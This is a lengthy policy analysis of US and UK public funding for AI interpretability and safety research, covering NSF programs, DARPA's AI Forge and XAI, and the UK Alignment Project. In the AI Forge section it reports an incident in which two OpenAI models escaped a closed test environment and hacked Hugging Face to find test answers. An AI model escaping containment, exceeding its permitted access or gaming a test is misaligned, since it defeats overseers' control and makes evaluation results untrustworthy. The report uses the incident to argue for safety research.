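NSF's main program on AI safety was *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF published the call on February 27, 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, contributed $5 million because it was worried about risks from advanced AI. On October 31, 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each.

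NSF's summaries don't describe any of the 11 projects as a study of what goes on inside a model. Most are about machines that learn to act in the physical world. Princeton is building a monitor that steps in when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something dangerous. The University of Virginia generates rare but realistic traffic situations to make driving software fail. Virginia Tech and Berkeley work on power systems. Only two summaries, from Harvard and a team at UCLA and Illinois, focus on systems that generate text or other sequences, and both projects aim for guarantees about a system's behavior.

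This result is awkward for people who expect open competition to find the important questions. The call's timing and wording partly explain it. The call came out three months after ChatGPT and asked for systems with strict safety guarantees, a requirement that suited experts in control and robotics. But a funder that wants interpretability research can't count on getting it by asking for work on AI safety in general. It has to name the topic, and can then let researchers choose the projects.

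NSF's biggest clear contribution to interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by the computer scientist David Bau. Northeastern University announced it on May 2, 2024, in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. The grant is for $9 million, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, and pays for a shared computing service rather than a particular study.

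A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A common type of high-end AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need ten of them just to load the model. Companies that run such models for customers generally sell the answers without giving access to the activations. With the Fabric, a researcher sends a short program over the internet that specifies which activations to read or change. The Fabric runs the program on a copy of the model that many users share and returns the results. The researcher could, for instance, switch off one candidate feature and see whether the model still solves a problem correctly.

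According to NDIF, the computing power comes from Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois that NSF also pays for, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps build the user community. So one award can support research at places that could never buy the hardware. The Fabric should also outlast any single research project. When a new open model comes out, a probe that a student trained on the old model is probably useless, but the Fabric's staff can load the new model and everyone can keep using the same tools.

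The Fabric works only with models whose developers have published the weights, so it can't help anyone examine a company's secret model. NSF chose it through ordinary merit review, which suggests that reviewers will back a tool as well as a theory. But a DARPA manager could have paid for the same thing and told every performer to use it, so the Fabric isn't an argument for grants alone.

When NSF announced the July 2025 institutes, it highlighted mental health, materials, education, human–AI collaboration and drug development, but not interpretability. Although some institutes do related work, NSF doesn't appear to have created one mainly to explain how models compute. The case for an interpretability institute therefore rests on how institutes have done in other subjects. In biomedicine, for example, long and flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute seems to have helped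 scientists produce more original work.

### The dispute over DARPA under Tony Tether

The conflict between the two models became public in the early 2000s. Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in June 2001, and university computer scientists soon began to complain. Two prominent ones, Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, published an editorial in *Science* in May 2005 and a longer version two months later. In *Computing Research*, they wrote that DARPA's support for computing research at universities had dropped by nearly half in three years. They blamed more secret programs, more restrictions on foreigners, and go/no-go reviews every 12 to 18 months. They thought these policies discouraged academics from taking part, and that DARPA had moved from leading-edge research to turning existing discoveries into usable technology.

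DARPA's own figures confirmed that its direct funding of computer science at universities fell 43%, from $214 million in fiscal year 2001 to $123 million in 2004. Its total spending on computer science rose slightly over the same period, from $546 million to $583 million.

Stephen Keckler, who was designing a new kind of processor, told IEEE Spectrum that the new two-year renewal cycle for DARPA grants was "a very short horizon". He added that university research became more confined and less creative when universities worked as subcontractors to companies. Leonard Kleinrock, an internet pioneer, turned down DARPA money after learning that graduate assistants on the project had to be American citizens.

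Tether told the House committee that DARPA had not decided to turn away from universities or basic research. The agency gave universities about $450 million a year across all subjects, and perhaps another $75 million through subcontracts. Its budget for basic research had more than tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005. Tether thought the money had moved toward work that combined several disciplines, and he cited DARPA's program on computers that learn from their users as an example of long-term research.

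Tether also criticized the complaints, writing that they "never clearly identify the specific research that is not being done" and seemed to assume that computer scientists deserved their old level of funding because they had done good work in the past. Tether argued that secure funding for established disciplines produces steady progress, but that technological revolutions more often come from outside those disciplines or between them.

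DARPA's written explanation of the drop makes it possible to check how much the reviews had to do with it:

| Area | To universities, 2001 | To universities, 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The program moved on to building a supercomputer |
| Intelligent software | $28 million | $8 million | The tools went into military applications |
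| Computer security | $20 million | $4 million | Much of the work became secret |
| Predicting terrorist threats | $11–12 million | None | Congress canceled the program |

These four changes add up to about $100 million, more than the whole $91 million drop. So the figures that critics usually quote are poor evidence that go/no-go reviews drove academics away. Secrecy, a decision by Congress, and DARPA's practice of handing mature work to companies are enough to explain the drop. The reviews may still have put good people off or made their research more cautious, but the spending totals can't show whether they did. Tether didn't regard the reviews as a mistake, and in testimony to Congress three years later still described passing such milestones as the basis for continued funding (Tether, 2008).

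DARPA's explanation doesn't fully answer the critics. Companies normally take over a technology once it works, but the critics were asking why DARPA hadn't started enough new university research to replace what it had finished. Tether had told the same committee in 2003 that DARPA was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited", which surprised computer scientists who had ideas but lacked funding. After the hearing, Wulf also took up the challenge to name research that wasn't being done, including a new basic model for computer security, reliable ways to write large programs, and an understanding of why slow brain cells easily do what is hard for fast computers.

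Both sides cited the internet in support of their view. Wulf said DARPA had paid for it when the agency "invested in people rather than projects". Tether replied that it came out of a project with a definite purpose, to link small computers so that they could do more, and that e-mail was an accident. Both may be right. DARPA picked a problem and good researchers, then gave them enough freedom to produce something it hadn't planned. In Fuchs's grid, it combined a mission set by the funder with loose control over the work.

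The most useful lesson from this episode for interpretability may be about secrecy. The AI Action Plan calls for DARPA to lead the new effort partly for military reasons. A tool that finds hidden flaws in a military model could also help an enemy exploit them, so there will be pressure to classify it. Most universities won't do classified work, and many of their students are foreign. A program could have strict milestones and still keep university researchers and students, as long as its results stayed public.

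### The strain on NSF

As DARPA's university funding shrank, more computer scientists applied to NSF. Proposals to its computing directorate more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, and the success rate fell to 16%, the lowest of any NSF directorate. The decline in DARPA funding was only one cause, since the top 24 computer science departments had also added nearly 300 faculty members.

A low success rate undermines the main attraction of this kind of funding, researchers' freedom to choose what they study, because it pushes them towards projects a nervous panel will approve. At a 16% success rate, a group has to write about six proposals for every grant it gets, compared with about three at 30%, the rate Wulf considered about right. Wulf reported that researchers were responding to the odds by recycling failed proposals and suggesting safer projects, and worried that timid professors would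 train timid students. How well panels can pick the best proposals is also disputed.

NSF's position since 2025 has been worse in some ways. In spring 2025 it ended more than 1,500 grants, many on diversity or misinformation, saying they no longer fit its priorities. In May the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused, and in January 2026 gave the agency about $8.75 billion. September's stopgap law extends that funding only into December.

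Institutes were vulnerable too. At the end of July 2025, NSF suspended hundreds of grants to UCLA after the government accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. One of them funded the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, which NSF had supported for about 25 years. In August, a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants. Nobody had claimed that the institute's research was poor, so better research would not have protected it.

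The stability of an NSF award also depends on whether the agency commits the whole sum at the start or pays in installments, as it does for the Fabric. According to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, a page from the award-tracking company HigherGov, NSF's commitment had grown from $1.6 million to $6.2 million by October 2025, so almost a third of the $9 million still depended on later decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration pushed research agencies to fund more multi-year awards up front. This protects each award from later budget cuts, although the agency can still end it and take back unspent money.

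Switching to up-front payment, however, reduces the number of new grants for several years. An agency with $100 million a year for five-year projects costing $1 million a year each can start 20 projects a year and keep 100 going if it pays in installments. In the first year after it switches to paying up front, it still owes $80 million to existing projects. The remaining $20 million covers the full $5 million cost of just four new ones. It can start eight in the second year, 12 in the third, 16 in the fourth, and 20 again in the fifth. Over those five years, it starts 40 fewer projects than it would have under installments, and applicants face much worse odds. A young field like interpretability would suffer more than most, because more of its researchers are looking for their first grant.

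NSF is still making long awards. In July 2026 it announced $83 million for systems that store and move scientific data, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation's future data backbone* (2026). One of the two largest projects, led by the Morgridge Institute, will get $24.5 million over five years. NSF could easily afford an interpretability institute on the same scale. But while the proposed rule on ending awards is pending, it is harder to say whether a researcher should plan a career around one.

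## The case for short projects on a list of government problems

A government that can't promise researchers five years of steady money may still be able to promise one year. Some officials therefore favor a mix of the two funding models, in which the government publishes a list of problems, researchers propose ways to solve them, and each award lasts about a year. On Fuchs's grid, the funder sets the mission, but the researchers choose the method and largely run the work.

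The main example is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced on June 1, 2026, to carry out the AI Action Plan's recommendation. The two agencies work with CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The argument for this arrangement is that it combines knowledge and resources held by different groups. Defense and intelligence officials know which AI failures would hurt them most, while researchers know which methods might work. Companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, and universities have students and a wider range of ideas. In DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge describes research that "requires both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work", which is hard for either side to do alone. Companies also have little reason to pay for this research because it has no immediate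 commercial use.

Marge's other argument is about speed. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), the slides for a talk in August, Marge points out that companies now release models more often than once a year, and contrasts "multi-year, rigid government procurement" with "fast-paced, 6-month venture cycles". The six months are the planned gap between calls for proposals, while each project lasts a year.

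### From a list of challenges to a demonstration

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026 for eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge*, lists 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. The report doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, so the people who will do the research seem to have had little say in the questions. A list that eight competing companies can agree on may also leave out problems that one of them doesn't want studied.

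On the day it published the report, DARPA also asked universities what they could contribute. Under this request for information, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), they had three weeks to reply. Each university could send one response, with a senior administrator's approval. DARPA received nearly 130. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform, sets out the next steps in *About AI Forge*:

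1. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead, chooses some of the teams for a Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their ideas, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university.
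6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

AI Forge gives the decision to a council instead of to one DARPA program manager or NSF's merit review. Marge's slides also show one advisory board for the AI companies and another for the national security agencies. The companies supply computing power and credits for using their models, and in return they get early access to software and a chance to meet possible recruits.

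In its June request, DARPA mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overhead. An AI Forge team could therefore spend up to $1.5 million in one year, more than seven times the yearly amount of a small NSF grant, which is about $200,000. Computing is additional, since applicants estimate what they need but leave its cost out of their main budget. That makes AI Forge much better suited than CLARA to work on very large models.

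It's less clear how much the companies' credits will help with interpretability. Credits normally buy only a model's answers, so a team that wants to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder may still have to use an open model, perhaps through the National Deep Inference Fabric. Unless companies grant more access than usual, the credits will mainly help teams that study models through their inputs and outputs.

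The limit of one abstract per university also affects who gets chosen. A university with five interpretability groups gets one entry, the same as a university with none. If two groups at one university both apply, Riverside Research will consider only the first abstract that meets the rules. Universities therefore have to hold their own contests, and administrators may have to choose between research ideas outside their field. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining any number of other universities' teams.

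The odds of winning will probably be poor. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If that means eight, and 100 universities apply to each of two calls a year, the success rate would be 4%, a quarter of the 16% that alarmed computer scientists at NSF in 2004. But a five-page abstract takes much less time to write than a full NSF proposal, and losing teams can try again six months later.

### No go/no-go reviews, and no announced winners

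GovSignals lists no go/no-go review between the award and the final demonstration, though Riverside Research could still write milestones into its subcontracts. DARPA's challenge report calls for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" but sets no thresholds, so an AI Forge team knows what question to answer but not what result would count as a pass. CLARA's manager, by contrast, published measures for each phase.

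The end date partly replaces a review. If a project goes badly, the government loses at most a year's funding, and nobody has to decide to cancel it. But a project that goes well also stops unless the council or someone else finds more money for it, so the program is easier on researchers during the year than a typical DARPA program but harder on them at the end. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals has explained how a successful team would continue, or how the council will judge the demonstrations.

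The first call had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the platform then showed no active projects. In late November, its home page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, still listed no winners and still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. DARPA may have chosen teams without announcing them. Even so, there was no public sign of a funded project almost six months after the launch, which is slow for a program meant to move quickly. CLARA, by comparison, had a planned award lag of 132 days. That comparison is slightly unfair because the six months are counted from DARPA's June request for information, which wasn't yet a call.

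DARPA anticipated that contract negotiations might delay projects, so it asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with the government's standard terms within 30 days of being chosen, and if not, which terms had held it up. University lawyers often object to restrictions on publishing and to clauses on who owns the results. These negotiations matter more for a one-year project than for a five-year one, because a three-month delay would equal a quarter of the project's length. The government could also revise its list of problems in the meantime.

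### What changed between the two lists

DARPA's second list has nine challenges, down from 15. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, control from five to three, and robustness from five to two. The remaining two challenges are in a new area, AI assurance, which covers verifying AI systems' results and justifying continued trust in them. The table shows what happened to the original interpretability challenges. The matches between the two lists are approximate because they are based mainly on the challenges' titles.

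| First list, under interpretability | What DARPA wanted | Closest item on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | "Predict Emerging Failure" |
| Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | Trace a failure to its cause after many steps, without seeing inside the model | "Establish Causal Accountability" |
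| Automated interpretability at scale | Generate explanations automatically and check that they are true | None |
| Agentic AI interpretability | Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions | None under interpretability, though agents are the subject of the control challenges |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Check scientific results from systems that know more than human experts | "Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise", now under assurance |

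The cut is smaller than it looks. The challenge on scientific discovery was not really about explaining models, so interpretability lost two challenges rather than three. The other areas also shrank, and interpretability's share of the list fell from a third to about 22%, or from about 27% if the scientific challenge doesn't count. The new challenges may also be broader, in which case a team could still propose automated explanations as a way to predict failures.

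The change in emphasis matters more than the numbers. On the first list, the goal of the causal interpretability challenge was a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", which is about as close to ambitious interpretability as a defense program is likely to get. DARPA also mentioned using the same tools to extract new scientific concepts from models. The second list's question about interpretability is whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find their causes, and correct them. This is a pragmatic goal that a team could meet with a probe that gives a reliable warning, even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

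Critics of mission lists worry about this kind of drift. Neither list has an obvious place for a basic question such as what the right units are for describing a network. A professor who cares about that question can present it as a step towards predicting failures, but has 12 months to show the council something that works. If enough professors choose something easier to demonstrate, the list will have changed what the field studies, even though the government never refused to fund basic research.

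How serious the crowding-out objection is depends on what would have happened to the money and the researchers otherwise. NSF's open call on AI safety in 2023 produced no project clearly about interpretability, so two challenges that name interpretability may well do more for the field than that call did. The objection would be much stronger if NSF treated AI Forge as its contribution to interpretability and cut its ordinary grants on the subject, but the agency hasn't announced any plan to do so.

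Frequent revision also has drawbacks. DARPA will normally issue two new lists before a 12-month project finishes. A team could win money for automated interpretability in the first cycle and learn a few months later that the topic was no longer on the list. Losing teams may submit a revised idea in a later cycle, but only if it fits that cycle's challenges. DARPA made the first revision before any project could have produced results, so the revision did not draw on the teams' experience.

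On the other hand, a list that changes twice a year can include problems raised by recent events. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that such incidents show why Congress should fund research that companies won't do by themselves. He points out that OpenAI had no line of code to fix, because nobody had written the behavior into the models. An agency with a five-year plan might have to wait for the next plan to respond, while AI Forge could add a challenge within months. Its second list includes one on keeping AI systems within authorized bounds, but the incident may not be the reason, since the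 first list already had one on secure test environments.

### Who can do the work

AI Forge will pay doctoral students' stipends and tuition, but only for one year of a degree that usually takes five or six. Recruiting new students is also difficult because American departments mostly admit them once a year, to start in the fall. If a professor's project begins in December, a new student can't join until it is about three quarters over. So the work will go to students, postdocs and engineers whom the professor already employs, which favors established groups with tools that already work.

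A one-year award could be very useful to those groups. A student might spend the year testing a method on a much larger model and get a thesis chapter out of it. This works only if another grant pays for the student's remaining years, so short awards depend on longer ones to train the people they employ.

Security rules narrow the pool further. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreigners can take part, and someone on an H-1B work visa can even be the technical lead. But every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and two identity documents, and get approval before joining the pitch phase. For the fundamental research it funds, DARPA also checks key people for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to its *Grant cooperative agreements*.

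These rules are milder than the ones that led Leonard Kleinrock to turn down DARPA's money, since foreign graduate students can join an AI Forge team once they have approval. They could still keep good people out of the program. An excellent professor who is new to the country can't lead a project, and a team with a few weeks to prepare may leave out a student whose paperwork might cause a delay.

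Secrecy, a major reason DARPA's university funding fell in the early 2000s, is less of a problem so far. AI Forge projects must qualify as fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results researchers normally publish. Teams should also release what they build under permissive open-source licenses. But in its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified work, so it may be keeping that option open.

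### A shorter list in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried a broader version of the same idea. Its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, opened on July 30, 2025, with £15 million. The two priority questions were how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers from any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing resources.

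The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and asked those teams for full proposals. Each team had about four weeks to improve its proposal with an adviser from the institute before expert reviewers and a final board assessed it. Sixty projects won funding from a total that had grown to £27 million, an average of around £450,000 each.

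About one applicant in 13 succeeded, another low rate. But more than 90% of the losing teams had written only a short first application, and most shortlisted teams won, so applicants who did a lot of work had a good chance of being funded. The advisers also gave the government some influence over the projects before they started, without milestones, whereas a DARPA program manager exerts much of this influence after the award.

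The two broad questions attracted people whose work would not have fit easily on DARPA's list. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. A Stanford team is testing a way to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system whose reasoning is easier to inspect. These are the three projects the institute chose to describe, and none is mainly a study of how an existing network computes. NSF's safety program had a similar result.

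The institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025. It announced the winners on February 20, 2026, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was almost seven months after the launch, though some teams may have heard earlier. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is also a funder. Their money lets the government support more projects, but it also means the companies help pay for research into the risks of their own products.

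In February, the institute promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer. Its website, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who narrowly missed out on the first round and spent the spring improving a proposal may have had nowhere to submit it. Researchers who depend on repeated calls can't be sure of the next one, because a government can cancel it without breaking a promise to any grant holder.

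### Bigger bets, prizes and fast grants

NSF is trying a much larger mix of the two models in a program called X-Labs. According to Granted AI, a website for finding grants, NSF makes these awards as other transactions instead of grants. A team can get up to $1.5 million in the first phase and up to $50 million a year in the second. Applicants write an eight-page proposal, and NSF invites some of them to an oral defense in which the written proposal plays no part. An AI institute gets about $4 million a year, so a full X-Lab could get more than ten times as much.

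One X-Labs topic was quantum systems, with a deadline of July 24, 2026. NSF could use the same two-phase structure for interpretability. A small first phase would show whether a team could work together and had a plausible plan, and the second could pay for engineers and computing at a larger scale than AI Forge can. But $50 million a year is a lot to risk on one team's view of how networks work while experts still disagree about what a network's basic units are.

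Others want the government to spend small amounts quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo separate from Kraprayoon's, recommends fast, flexible grants, prizes, tax credits, and promises to buy interpretability tools once they exist. It also suggests that agencies attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses, then sign research agreements with interpretability groups to fix them. This would give researchers a list of problems found in actual tests, which may be a better source than a workshop.

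The memo argues for urgency by comparing two forecasts. Companies have estimated that it will take five to ten years to reliably understand how models work inside, while some experts expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both are right, ten months is too long for an agency to spend choosing a grant. But the first forecast also implies that a one-year project can provide only a small part of that understanding, so an agency would need a way to build on the projects that work.

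Prizes and purchase promises require the government to define success in advance. The memo suggests that developing standard measures of interpretability could be useful, but calls this "potentially premature". Without such measures, a prize for finding planted flaws would be much easier to judge than one for the best explanation of a model. Fast grants avoid this problem because the funder only has to decide whether an idea is worth trying.

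The main proposal for prizes in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S.3336), which Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced with Jim Banks, a Republican. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition for interpretability, and another for robustness, within 270 days of becoming law. The department would have to consider whether an entry advances widely applicable principles, has practical value in high-risk uses, and is likely to set a standard for government or industry. An entry could do very well on the first criterion and badly on the second, and the bill lets the department decide how much each should count.

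The bill authorizes $10 million to cover both competitions for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. That would pay for about six AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, or 100 fast grants of $100,000. Prize money can attract more work than it pays for, because the losers pay their own costs. For the same reason, a prize suits company teams and well-funded laboratories better than a student with a good idea and no access to computing. The bill allows a separate phase for basic research, with its own group of contestants, which could help if the department offered some of the money early.

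Dorshow calls passing the bill a first step. In *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action on the bill since its introduction on December 3, 2025. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

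## What happened to the fixed evaluation plan in DARPA's Explainable AI program

A prize for the best explanation of an AI model would need a way to judge which explanation is best. DARPA planned to develop one in its Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, a website for the program's software. The agency published a detailed evaluation plan before it chose any teams, so readers can check which parts lasted.

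XAI overlapped with interpretability research, but DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain themselves to their users. One such user might be an intelligence analyst who knows the subject but not machine learning and has to decide whether to act on a computer's recommendation. Some teams studied the inner workings of neural networks. Others built simpler models, or treated a model as a black box and inferred an approximate explanation from its behavior.

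### The plan in 2016

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), divided the program into two phases. For the first 18 months, teams would demonstrate their systems on test problems they chose. For the next 30 months, a government evaluator would test the systems on shared problems in two areas: finding events of interest in large collections of video and other data, and controlling simulated vehicles such as drones. The evaluator would also test ordinary machine learning systems as a baseline. By 2021, DARPA should have been able to tell which approaches produced the best explanations and how much accuracy they lost in doing so.

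David Gunning, the program's first manager, expected 8 to 12 technical teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team working on the psychology of explanation. His slides for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), give these figures and list five kinds of measure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | What it covers | Example: an analyst reviews videos that a system has flagged |
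|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users find the explanation clear and useful | The analyst rates each explanation |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system well enough to predict it | The analyst guesses which of ten new videos the system will flag |
| Task performance | Whether users do their own job better | The analyst reports more real events and fewer false alarms |
| Trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should | The analyst accepts its correct flags and overrules its mistakes |
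| Correctability | Whether users can find and fix errors | The analyst notices that the system confuses loading a truck with unloading it, and corrects this |

DARPA treated correctability as extra credit, because correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning methods of the time.

These measures can conflict. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and an analyst working alone is right 70% of the time. An explanation so persuasive that the analyst always agrees with the system would raise the analyst's accuracy to 80%. It would do well on task performance but badly on trust, because the analyst would accept all of the system's mistakes. The plan didn't assign weights to the measures, so it left open whether such an explanation was good.

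None of the five measures directly tests whether an explanation is true of the model. DARPA told applicants in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation didn't have to persuade users that it was correct, but only had to give them an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. Testing users' mental models would expose some false explanations, because people who believed them would predict the system badly. But if a network recognized trucks by the road underneath them, a user who thought it relied on the wheels would still predict its output correctly most of the time. This would have been a serious gap in a program meant to find out how networks compute.

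The psychology team had perhaps the hardest milestone. It had a year to summarize existing theories of explanation. By month 24, it was supposed to deliver a computational model, software to predict how well an explanation would work, and then check the predictions each year against the results of the technical teams' evaluations. Accurate software would have let researchers screen many explanations without recruiting people to read them.

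DARPA set a schedule for the technical teams but didn't specify scores they had to reach. The teams had to demonstrate their systems at months 6 and 12, undergo one evaluation in months 14 to 16 and two more in the second phase, and deliver software at the end. They also had to attend six program reviews and write monthly reports. DARPA called measuring the effectiveness of explanations "a research challenge in its own right", and left the evaluator and the teams to work out the detailed metrics during the first phase.

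XAI's published schedule didn't include a go/no-go review. DARPA asked applicants to propose all four years of work as a single base effort, whereas the second phase of its current CLARA program is an option that the agency can decline. DARPA did reserve the right to pay for XAI in stages and asked applicants to suggest measurable milestones, so individual contracts may have been stricter than the call for proposals.

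### What changed

The program began in May 2017, nine months after the call for proposals, with 11 technical teams, seven of them led by universities, and a psychology team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The work was unclassified, foreign researchers could take part, and DARPA didn't expect to restrict publication of fundamental research. Academics who had complained about the agency under Tony Tether would have found little to object to in these terms.

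XAI cost $17.4 million in fiscal year 2018, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), part of a budget request to Congress. DARPA put the figure for 2019 at $18.8 million and asked for $26.1 million for 2020, partly to pay for more testing. If all the 2018 money had been split equally among the 12 teams, each would have received about $1.5 million, which is within the range Gunning had given applicants.

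The size of the program therefore matched the plan, but the testing didn't:

| | Plan in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical teams | 8 to 12 | 11 |
| Rounds of evaluation | Three | Three |
| Problems in the second phase | Common problems set by a government evaluator | Varied problems in different domains |
| Psychology team's model | Software that predicts how well explanations work | A theoretical model and advice on measurement |
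| Final year | A last comparison on the common problems | User studies, with a new system for scoring their quality |

DARPA gave up the common problems gradually. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update six months into the program, still listed candidate problems, including answering questions about images, recognizing activities in video, playing strategy games and steering vehicles. In March 2019, DARPA told Congress that it would evaluate the teams on "government-selected test problems" the following year.

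*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an article by Gunning and Aha published that summer, was vaguer. They wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems, and the second phase, previously called "Comparative Evaluations", was now called "Government Evaluations". DARPA eventually dropped the common problems and let the teams work in varied domains.

The teams' early choices of problem suggest why a common test was hard to arrange. Of the eight teams working on data analysis, four had chosen to answer questions about images. The others were detecting pedestrians, following events across a network of cameras, recognizing steps in cooking videos, and analyzing news and social media. Six teams worked on autonomy, including three that also worked on data analysis. Three of the six used the strategy game StarCraft II or planned to, and another flew simulated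 drones. A common test on any single problem would have required many of the teams to adapt their systems to a new task, which might have taken time away from the explanations.

DARPA abandoned the computational model at about the time it was due. In its March 2019 budget request, about two months before the deadline, the agency still planned to demonstrate that the model could predict how well the teams' explanations would perform. The schedule in Gunning and Aha's article lists a "theoretical model" instead of a computational one. In a 2021 retrospective on the program, Gunning, his successor Matt Turek and two colleagues wrote that the computational model had proved "a bridge too far".

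The psychology team seems to have kept its place after missing this milestone. It gave the other teams a framework for their experiments and advice on what to measure. In November 2021, three of its members, Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, published *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, which sets out ways a system can help its users understand it. They suggested that the scorecard might help people compare different approaches, which the second phase was originally supposed to do with experiments.

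The measures changed less than the problems did. Gunning and Aha's list for the first evaluation keeps satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust, drops correctability, and adds "explanation goodness", a check of each explanation against a list of criteria. Each team also had to measure its own model's accuracy, since a team could make its model easier to explain by making it less accurate.

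### Three evaluations and 12,700 participants

The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, and David Aha led its work. The first evaluation took place in the fall of 2018, slightly later than planned. Each team chose its own task and ran its own experiment from the laboratory's template, which had four conditions. Some people would use the system without explanations, and some would use it with full explanations. Others would get partial explanations, to test which parts mattered. A control group would use a good existing system that couldn't produce explanations.

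This design is sensible because the team's model might be more accurate than the existing system, which could improve people's performance even without explanations. The condition without explanations tests for this. If people do equally well with and without the explanations, the improvement over the existing system comes from the model.

Two more evaluations followed in the second phase. For the final year, the program built a system for scoring how well each team had designed its user study, not how good its explanations were. This was useful because a team running its own study can easily choose a weak comparison or the wrong participants. But even well-designed studies don't show which team explains better when one is about drones and the other is about photographs.

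About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Turek's July 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 (15%) in person or by video call.

These totals show that DARPA got groups of machine learning researchers to test their ideas on large numbers of people. They don't show how much the explanations helped, or whether the individual experiments were large. If the participants had been spread evenly over 11 teams, three evaluations and four conditions, each group would have had about 96 people, only 14 of them supervised.

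To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, an experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the true difference in standard deviations. With 96 people per group, a team could detect a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. With 14, it could detect only a very large difference of about one standard deviation. The real studies surely varied, and experiments need fewer people when each person tries several versions. But a supervised study of specialists could easily have been too small to detect a useful improvement.

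Unsupervised studies have a different weakness. DARPA wanted to help people such as intelligence analysts, and told applicants that the evaluators would choose participants with average expertise in the problem. People who do small online tasks can judge whether an explanation of a photograph makes sense, but their answers are much weaker evidence of whether an analyst would catch a false alarm after six hours of watching surveillance video.

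Turek's slides also list lessons from the studies, citing a report on the first phase. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough.

Without a common problem, the teams are hard to rank. If team A's explanations raised its users' scores by ten points and team B's raised them by two, A might have better explanations, or B might have picked an easier task. The slides don't support a ranking anyway, because they don't give the size of any team's effect on its users.

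### Did a review stop any team?

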